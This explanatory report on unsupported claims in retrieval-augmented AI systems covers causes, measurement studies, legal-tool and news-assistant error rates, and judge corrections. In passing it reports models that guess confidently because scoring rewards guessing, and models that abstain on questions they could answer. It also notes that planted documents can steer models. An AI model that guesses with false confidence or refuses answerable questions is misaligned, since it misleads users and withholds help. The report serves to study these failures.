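When an error comes from the source, the citation is still accurate. A case handler who opens the leaflet will find the 60-day limit there, and may also notice that the leaflet was published ten years ago.

That leaflet also came from an outside agency, which once had a reason to write "60 days". The office can ask the agency when the limit changed or request a correction. If the assistant invents an exception for medical grounds, no official decided to create one. The organisations that built and used the system are then the obvious ones left to hold responsible, and this has already mattered in court.

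Someone may have written "60 days" in the model's training data. Rathkopf's definition of hallucination excludes falsehoods inherited from training data. To apply that exclusion to a commercial chatbot, an office would need to know where the model learned the falsehood, which it has little hope of finding out. It doesn't need to know this if it judges claims against the retrieved context.

### The case for counting only falsehoods

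Despite these differences, the applicant who appeals on day 45 misses the deadline whether "60 days" came from an old leaflet or from the model. A source error may even do more damage overall, because the leaflet can mislead every case handler whose search returns it, while an invented deadline might appear in one answer and not recur when someone repeats the question.

Unsupported claims that are true need not mislead anyone about the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that such claims should not be called hallucinations and that finding false claims matters more than finding unsupported ones. In one of their tests, a small Llama model produced 1,782 claims, of which 91% were true but only 37% were supported. A filter that removed every unsupported claim would therefore have discarded more than half of the claims even though they were true. The prompt had asked the model to draw half its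 material from its own knowledge, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary RAG systems.

They also tested what happens when the documents are wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates and places, and measured how well different methods separated true answers from false ones. On their scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A method that checked only whether the passages supported an answer scored −0.03, because a false answer copied from an altered passage looks well supported.

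Sometimes an unsupported answer protects the applicant. If the search returns only the old leaflet, and the model learned the new limit in training and answers "30 days", the answer has no support in the retrieved documents but prevents a missed deadline. A developer who forces the model to follow its documents would lose that benefit. *When Context Misleads* (2026) therefore proposes a method that weighs the retrieved context against the user's prompt and the model's stored knowledge, rather than always trusting or always distrusting it.

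On this view, an office should measure accuracy and give more weight to errors that do more harm:

expected harm = Σ P(claim i is false) × harm if someone acts on claim i

Suppose a wrong deadline does 10 units of harm and a wrong office address does 1. If system A's 60 source errors are all wrong deadlines and its other 5 errors are wrong addresses, A does 605 units of harm. If all 65 of system B's errors are wrong addresses, B does 65. A scores better on groundedness but does more than nine times as much harm. Severity-weighted accuracy correctly ranks B above A, and calculating it doesn't require knowing where the errors came from.

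Inventing claims may not be a new kind of failure. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reduces it to generalisation, the old machine-learning problem that a model trained on some cases will get others wrong. Dantart stresses how harmful fabricated legal authorities are, but also concedes that lawyers misused authorities long before they had chatbots.

### Which differences survive?

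The objection is right that an unsupported falsehood does no more harm than an equally serious source error that someone relies on in the same way. Severity-weighted accuracy measures that harm better than groundedness does.

But to calculate it, someone has to know which claims are false. An office can find that out for a test set by paying experts, but not for each new answer as it arrives. If it already knew the correct deadline in every case, it would hardly need the assistant. The formula also leaves out whether anyone catches the error in time:

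expected uncaught harm = Σ P(claim i is false) × harm if someone acts on it × P(nobody catches it first)

Support affects the last factor, detection, because comparing an answer with the passages can catch "60 days" when the passage gives 30, but not when it gives 60. System B therefore keeps its advantage in detection only if case handlers or an automatic checker make that comparison. Otherwise, which system does more harm depends only on how serious each one's 65 errors are.

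Unsupported claims and ordinary mistakes also need different fixes, even when errors are weighted by severity. An office can use severity-weighted accuracy to find out that its assistant does too much harm, but not whether to update the documents or call the software company.

Another reason to count true but unsupported claims is that they show how much of a system's accuracy depends on the model's training data, which the office can't update. System B's 75 such claims were true on the day of the test. If the rules change, some may become false even though the office has updated every document. Rathkopf similarly warns that a good track record does not guarantee future performance. When the training data includes a change that the documents lack, the safest answer would give the leaflet's limit and warn that it may be out of date, so that the case handler knows to check.

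The point about false authority holds only in part. A planted document can supply a citation just as persuasive as a misgrounded one, and a reader who opens it will seem to find the claim confirmed. The missing author makes no difference to the applicant's loss, but it may matter a great deal when she asks someone to explain the error.

Fadeeva and colleagues' method suggests that support and truth should be measured together. Although they define hallucination as falsehood, regardless of support, their method first estimates whether a claim is supported and then judges its truth differently depending on the result. With the altered passages, it scored 0.48. The best general method that did not separate supported from unsupported claims scored 0.45, so separating them brought a small gain.

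### The dispute over the word

According to Šekrst's *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026), the term "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where it described distorted or invented details in generated images. Critics call it a misnomer. A person who hallucinates experiences something that isn't there, but Šekrst sees no such experience behind a model's output, only a probabilistic process. Rathkopf agrees that the word misleads but suspects it is too entrenched to replace.

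One alternative is "confabulation", psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. It suits a model that makes up a deadline when the search returns none. But researchers have also given this word special meanings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that persist however one rephrases the question, and "semantic illusion" for errors that disappear with rephrasing.

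Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses for speech produced with indifference to truth. Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*), so the term can cover claims that are right by luck. But it may be too broad. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies it to ChatGPT "even when it says true things". If the term were used that way for the benefits assistant, it would describe all four cells of the table, including a correct report of the current rule, and would not help a case handler decide which answer to check.

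*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination as one of several forms of bullshit and proposes an index of a model's indifference to truth. Others doubt that the concept applies. Frankfurt's bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is up to, which seems to require intentions, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that the term does not apply in his exact sense. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's errors.

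Hicks and colleagues care about the choice of term because it shapes what policymakers and the public expect of the technology. A case handler can apply the term "unsupported claim" by reading the passage, without first deciding whether a machine can perceive, remember or intend anything.

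## Why do models add claims that the documents do not contain?

Models add unsupported claims mainly when the retrieved passages do not answer the question, when something learned in training conflicts with the passages, or when the model mixes up passages about different things. Training that rewards guessing makes models more likely to answer even when the passages do not contain the answer, and a system that searches repeatedly can base later steps on claims it made up earlier.

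### When the passages do not answer the question

A search returns the passages most similar to the question, which may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but mentions no laboratory. The model is still instructed to answer, and the name of a famous laboratory is a probable continuation.

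In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how models respond in this situation. They call a context sufficient if it yields a plausible answer to the question. The answer does not have to be true, so an outdated leaflet that gives a 60-day limit is sufficient context for a question about the deadline. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

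Human experts labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and context, and judged the context insufficient in 45% of them. The models responded to those questions as follows:

| Model | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 10% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 23% | 62% |

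The correct answers are unsupported too, so the models made unsupported claims in 27% to 50% of these cases. There were only 52 such questions, so a single response changes a model's figure by about two percentage points. Even with sufficient context, the share of wrong answers ranged from 3% for Claude to 25% for Gemma.

Models often guess correctly, which makes guessing harder to discourage. On three larger sets of questions, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some questions needed only a yes or no, and for others the model had already learned the answer in training. The standard prompt may also have encouraged guesses, because it required every response to end with "The answer is:".

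Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Some of this fall is desirable, since many of the passages did answer the question. More worryingly, Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly with no context, but 66% wrongly when the context was insufficient. The 66% covers only a subset of the questions, which were probably harder, so the passages may not explain the whole difference. The researchers suggest that any context makes a model more confident, but they did not test this.

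*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found a different result with newer models. Its knowledge base was a wiki about the computer game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. This version could answer 700 of the test questions, while another 300 were about features that the wiki described only later. One asked how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides, when the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the models correctly declined to answer an average of 17% of the 300 questions without retrieval and 56% with five retrieved passages. Seeing the other four materials listed probably makes it easier to tell that copper is missing.

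More than four in ten unanswerable questions still get an unsupported response. One model said that copper horse armor, which exists and provides 4 points, was not a recognised item and therefore provided 0.

This failure does not seem much less common in stronger models. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a related multiple-choice test that included some of the strongest recent models. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by 10.8 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.1 for ChatGPT Astra. The increases for the other six models were smaller and not statistically significant. The strongest models may therefore be somewhat better at detecting a missing answer,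 but an 11-point rise is small when no correct option remains.

### When training and documents disagree

Suppose the search returns the current rule, which sets a 30-day limit, but the old 60-day limit appeared many times in the model's training data. The retrieved passage makes "30" more probable as the next token, while the model's parameters make "60" more probable.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, traced the two influences inside Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, using answers from RAGTruth. Such a model computes each next token in a series of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages. A feed-forward network then adds information stored in the parameters. The researchers gave each influence a score:

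context score = cos(e, x)

memory score = JSD(q before, q after)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token it is writing, and e is the average representation of the 10% of passage tokens that a head attends to most. The cosine measures how similar the two are. The second formula measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's next-token probabilities, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

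Context scores were higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Hallucinated answers had higher memory scores, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination were often "copying heads", which copy words from the input. Usually, the heads had attended to the right material, but the model lost it while generating the answer. In the deadline example, the model would attend to "30 days" in the rule, lose it, and write "60" because the later layers push the output towards that number.

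To test whether these components have a causal role, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that accurate answers depend on these components, but it is weaker evidence about what goes wrong when a model hallucinates without such interference. A high memory score also shows only that a network changed the prediction, and the change may be appropriate.

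Models can also readily favor the passage over what they learned in training. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that two small models, Llama-2 and Phi-2, relied less on memory when a passage contained the answer, and took a shortcut by predicting the answer directly from its words in the passage.

In the simplest kind of conflict, recent commercial models nearly always follow the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. This tendency keeps answers grounded in the document, but it is alarming if someone has planted that document. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradicting sentence, the figures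 fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second situation, models resisted more when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence in 85% of cases about obscure subjects but only 54% about popular ones.

Large models can still answer from memory when a document contradicts what they learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, partly because small models had never learned some of the facts and so had no memorised answer to give. Rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points, so a test with one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word their questions differently.

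Overall, strong models readily accept a short, clear contradiction, but they rely more on memory again once they have committed to an answer. Facts that change may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that how changeable a fact is was the best predictor that a model would resist the context. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. A benefits deadline is more likely to change than facts like these.

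### When passages about different people or things get merged

Two applicants may both be called Ana Costa. One retrieved passage records that Ana Costa appealed on 3 March, and another that Ana Costa withdrew an appeal. If the assistant writes that she appealed on 3 March and later withdrew, each half of the sentence matches a passage, but the passages do not show that they are about the same person.

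Errors can begin in the search. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a study of company documents, argues that an embedding does not encode which person, product or firm a passage belongs to. Two files about different people with the same name and similar problems can therefore be almost indistinguishable in the search. The model then receives both, often without the case number or date of birth that would tell them apart.

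In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested whether models could keep apart documents about different subjects with the same name. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list such subjects, to assemble documents about, for example, several people called Michael Jordan, and then asked questions such as where Michael Jordan studied. Leading models of the time often gave an ambiguous answer or merged facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) used 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects, and showed that models could write biographies in which the individual facts were true but the combination was false. A checker that examines one claim at a time can give such a biography a high groundedness score.

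Models also substitute one thing for another when only their names are similar. Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B about Minecraft's Sulfur Cube, which their document collection did not cover. The model correctly abstained after one search, but after searching further, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

Entity confusion remains common in 2026 systems. *A-RAG* (2026) presents an agentic system and classifies its errors at two levels. Entity confusion was the largest second-level category on both sets of questions, at 40% and 71%. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar problem outside RAG, in models that plan actions for robots. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, six leading models abstained only 2.6% of the time. None of these studies compares successive generations of models on merging, so they don't show whether the problem is shrinking.

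The harm from a mix-up depends on what the system can do. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) rates opening the wrong document as low risk and deleting or cancelling the wrong item as critical. A system that only reads documents can still do harm when someone publishes or acts on the result, as happened to publishers in Munich when an AI system confused them with other firms.

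### Long and contradictory contexts

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also brings in more passages that only look relevant. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that this irrelevant material makes answers worse. Models also often miss useful information in the middle of a long input, a problem Mishra and colleagues describe as "lost in the middle".

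The extra text may not contain more answers. When Joren and colleagues lengthened the context from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context hardly changed. Thakur and colleagues found that models correctly abstained less often with ten passages than with five. Rewriting the query and reranking the results should improve the search, but all 12 models they tested correctly abstained less often when these steps were added. A likely explanation is that, when the answer is absent, better search finds passages that more convincingly appear to contain it.

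Removing doubtful passages helps only if the system can identify them. Geissler and colleagues filtered out passages with low retrieval scores before the model wrote its answer. On one set of expert questions, the share of answers consistent with the reference rose from 53% to 60%. On a set of financial questions, it fell from 60% to 50% because the search had given the correct passages low scores and the filter discarded them.

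Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. If the context includes both the 30-day rule and the old 60-day leaflet, the model has textual support for either number. In earlier experiments reviewed by Jeripity Venkata, models tended to follow the passage that agreed with their training, so a model that learned the old limit may give the 60-day limit and cite the leaflet.

In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every task with conflicting sources, while many other models relied on one source. But Claude also abstained on 26% of questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5, so its success with contradictions may partly reflect a general readiness to abstain. For long contexts, abstention in the Minecraft test was not linked to release date, which gives little reason to expect newer models to solve the problem on their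 own.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training causes models to guess and ordinary scoring keeps them guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, whether or not the model has documents.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular date has no way to work it out. The researchers prove a lower bound on the resulting errors:

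error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model, used as a classifier, fails to separate valid statements from errors. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, E is far larger than V, so the first correction is small. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

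Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance of being right, then:

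expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with a 20% chance of being right would lose 7 points on average by guessing.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search fails. Human feedback can strengthen this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

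The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring, but it does not show how much of a model's actual behaviour the scoring explains. Thakur and colleagues' results fit the argument well, since accuracy grew with model size but correct abstention did not. Without retrieval, extended reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison and raised it in none. With retrieval, the effect varied.

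Developers seem able to change how often a model abstains, but making it abstain on the right questions is much harder. In the Arctic test, models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time when the correct answer was available. ChatGPT Astra had the highest rate, which rose only to 74% when the correct answer was removed. A user would mostly see a cautious model, but its caution had little to do with whether it could answer.

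### When an agent builds on its own invention

Some questions need more than one search. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone asking for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project documents contain only the server's ID, so the system must then search elsewhere for that ID. If it takes the wrong ID from the documents, the second search can work correctly and still return the wrong server's specifications.

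Mishra and colleagues write the addition of a conclusion to the system's working memory, M, as:

M(t + 1) = M(t) ∪ {c(t)}

Here c(t) is the conclusion the model reaches at step t, and the model chooses its next action from everything in M.

Suppose a case file does not say which benefit an applicant receives, and the assistant concludes that it is housing benefit. It saves this conclusion to memory and searches for the housing benefit deadline. The search returns a real, current rule with a 60-day limit, and the assistant reports 60 days with an accurate citation. A case handler who opens the rule will find the 60-day limit there, but the assistant made up the type of benefit, which its final answer may not mention.

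Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of searching when they judged the passages insufficient. The average rate of correct abstention fell from 56% to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The experiment could not separate the effect of the follow-up searches from that of the additional text, so it does not prove that early invented claims caused the fall.

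The error analysis in *A-RAG* also suggests that agents shift failures from retrieval to reasoning. In a basic system, about half of the failures came from not finding the necessary documents. In the agentic system, 82% of failures on one set of questions were errors in the chain of reasoning. These figures are shares of each system's failures, so the agentic system may still have made fewer errors overall.

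Models can also stick to an early conclusion. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models that had already answered were less likely to accept a document that contradicted their answer. The documents in that experiment were false, so rejecting them was often right, but the same tendency could lead a model to keep a claim it made up even when a later passage corrects it.

Stronger models do not clearly avoid this problem. In the Minecraft test, repeated searching made models significantly less likely to correctly decline to answer in 30 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and significantly more likely in none. A more direct test would plant a false conclusion in the memory of agents built on older and newer models, then compare how often it appears in their final answers.

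## How often does it happen, and how is that measured?

Published rates range from under 1% to more than half, mainly because researchers count different things. In tests of commercial products, legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, and 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had a significant problem. Estimates for Google's AI Overviews range from 11%, for claims that the cited pages don't support, to about half.

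### Legal research tools

Legal publishers began selling AI research tools to lawyers in 2023. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of these claims. They registered their questions publicly before running them, so they could not select questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

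The 202 questions were about US law. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about law that varies between courts or had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 were based on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

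The researchers coded every answer by hand. They first marked it as correct, incorrect (if it contained any false information) or a refusal. They then sorted the correct answers by their citations:

- **Grounded:** the key statements cite relevant legal documents that support them.
- **Misgrounded:** the key statements have citations, but the sources do not support them or do not apply.
- **Ungrounded:** the key statements have no citations.

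Answers counted as hallucinated if they were incorrect or misgrounded, as incomplete if they were refusals or ungrounded, and as accurate only if they were both correct and grounded. A fourth rater, who had not seen the original codes, recoded 48 answers and reached the same final label for 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
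| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

The published figures do not all add up to 100%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering without documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, though much less than the vendors had said.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both have a hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI left far more questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, the hallucinated share is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 47% for Ask Practical Law AI. A complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI is therefore much less reliable than the 17% rate suggests.

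Many of the hallucinations involved real sources. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held in a case about fraudulent loans. It also described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules about the force of certain filing deadlines. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that the tool has misdescribed it.

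These rates do not measure unsupported claims as defined here. Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a tool faithfully repeated an overruled case from its database, because lawyers need current law. They did not count a correct statement with no citation, even if nothing the tool retrieved supported it.

The results are also old, since the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products.

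A newer legal test gives far lower figures. Dantart had 12 models draft responses to 75 tasks in Spanish law, each in three setups, and expert lawyers judged the 2,700 results without knowing which system had produced them. Without retrieval, the rate of false citations was above 30%. Basic retrieval cut that rate more than a hundredfold. A more elaborate system, which reranked its search results and checked its own drafts, brought error rates below 0.2%.

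The two studies measured different things, so the fall from 17% to 0.2% doesn't by itself show two years of progress. Dantart's metrics count false citations and fabricated facts, and he acknowledges that basic retrieval still left a significant risk of misgrounding. The Missouri answer cited a real decision, so it could pass a test for invented citations. Dantart also argues for the kind of design that came out best, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

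### AI assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much broader test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact.

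Significant issues appeared in 45% of the answers, and issues of any severity appeared in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The sourcing column comes closest to measuring unsupported claims, because the journalists judged whether the cited source supported what the assistant wrote. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a satirical Radio France segment and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. But the category also includes answers with no sources, and some of those may have been correct.

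The instructions may also have made sourcing harder, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this. The raters worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, so they knew the material well but had an interest in how it was treated.

The error rate depended heavily on the questions asked. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Changing the mix of breaking news and settled facts could roughly halve or double an assistant's measured error rate.

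The assistants have improved since an earlier, similar test by the BBC. Between the two rounds, the share of answers the BBC rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the larger study, where the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU left refusals out of its ratings, so an assistant could not lower its error rate by answering "I don't know", even when it did not know the answer.

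### Three rates for Google's AI Overviews

Three groups have measured how well the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support them, and their results differ widely.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% had support and 11.0% did not:

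- **7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages.** One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that no cited page mentioned.
- **2.7% contradicted a cited page.** One said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its sources said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- **1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed.**

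The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, which Google often cites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and used the HallOumi classifier to compare statements with their sources. The classifier found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of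 the cited pages advised. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

The third measurement comes from Oumi, the company behind that classifier. Oumi tested the overviews on short factual questions and found that they had become more accurate but less well supported. Agnoli and colleagues give the support rate in Oumi's test as 67%.

Xu and colleagues found the highest share of supported claims in health, at 94.8%, so the subject matter does not explain the gap between the first two studies. However, their sample had only 74 health overviews, which came from trending searches, most of them a few words long. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Google may also have changed the product between April and September.

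The two teams also tested for support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with its own citations. A true statement with the wrong link attached could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The teams also used different automated judges, which matters a good deal.

### When the judge makes mistakes

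Checking 98,000 claims by hand is impractical, so large studies use a model as the judge and have people check a sample. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 statements, of which people found 67 supported. The classifier accepted 51 of those 67 and 3 of the other 33, so most of its errors came from being too strict.

One can use these error rates to correct the overall result. If s is the true share of supported statements, the classifier should accept:

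measured share = s × 51/67 + (1 − s) × 3/33

Setting the measured share to 0.471 and solving for s gives:

s = (0.471 − 0.091) ÷ (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

This matches the corrected figure of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Although the judge agreed with people on 81 of the 100 statements, its mistakes had moved the result by almost ten percentage points. The correction is rough because it depends on so few hand-checked cases, and the researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%.

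Xu and colleagues used a better judge, which matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims. But they checked only 20 claims from each of their five categories, and the largest category, "clear" support, held 85% of all claims. If one in 20 of the claims in that category actually lacked support, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise by about four points.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, is more sceptical of automated judges in general. He cites research documenting 12 kinds of bias in them, including a preference for longer answers and for their own output. He also cites a test of RAGAS, a popular tool for scoring RAG systems, in which its agreement with human evaluators was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

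### Questions about things that are not there

Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, avoids the need for a judge by writing the answers before the documents. His benchmark, RIKER, fills a database with invented facts, such as who leases which property to whom and at what rent, then uses templates to turn the database into realistic documents. Because the database holds every fact, a program can score the answers exactly. The facts are invented, so no model can have learned them in training, and anyone who suspects that a model has since seen the test can generate a new one.

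Some questions need one document, and others need facts from several, such as the total monthly rent on all of one landlord's leases. A third kind tests whether the model makes things up. The database records which clauses a lease lacks as well as those it contains, so the software can identify when the correct response is that the answer isn't in the documents.

Roig tested more than 30 models with up to 200,000 tokens of documents. The best found over 80% of the answers when the documents came to 32,000 tokens, but did considerably worse with longer ones. Several models' hallucination rates rose above 70%. Finding facts and not inventing them were separate abilities, so a model could be excellent at the first and poor at the second. The paired test by Zhang, Peng and colleagues showed the same difference. An office would miss it by testing its assistant only on questions its documents answer.

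Template-written leases are tidier than a real office's files, and Roig presents his test as a minimum requirement. He argues that a system that fails on his documents will fail on real ones, but passing does not guarantee that it will work in practice.

Public leaderboards for grounding, such as FACTS Grounding and Vectara's, also give every model the same documents, but they rely on automated judges. This is a fair way to compare models. However, the scores are a poor guide to the error rate of a complete RAG system, because the model never has to search, and many errors begin in the search step.

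### From claims to answers

Even a low rate per claim can produce many faulty answers. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and the claims are independent, then an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Unsupported share of claims | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
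|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 11% | 44% | 69% | 90% |

For 99% of 20-claim answers to contain no unsupported claims, no more than about one claim in 2,000 could be unsupported.

The formula tends to overstate the share of faulty answers because it treats claims in the same answer as independent, even though one bad search can make several of them wrong.

The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied had about 13 claims on average. With 11% of claims unsupported, the formula predicts that 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim, but 58% did. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, but unsupported claims also cluster in the same overviews. In 64 overviews, no claim had support. Some of this clustering may come from the unreadable pages and changing forecasts. Still, a reader who finds one unsupported claim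 in an answer has good reason to check the others.

Longer answers seem to explain some of the gap between Westlaw's hallucination rate and that of Lexis+ AI, but less than half of it. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. As a rough estimate using the formula, if Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, the hallucinated share of its complete answers would rise from 21% to about 31%, compared with Westlaw's 44%.

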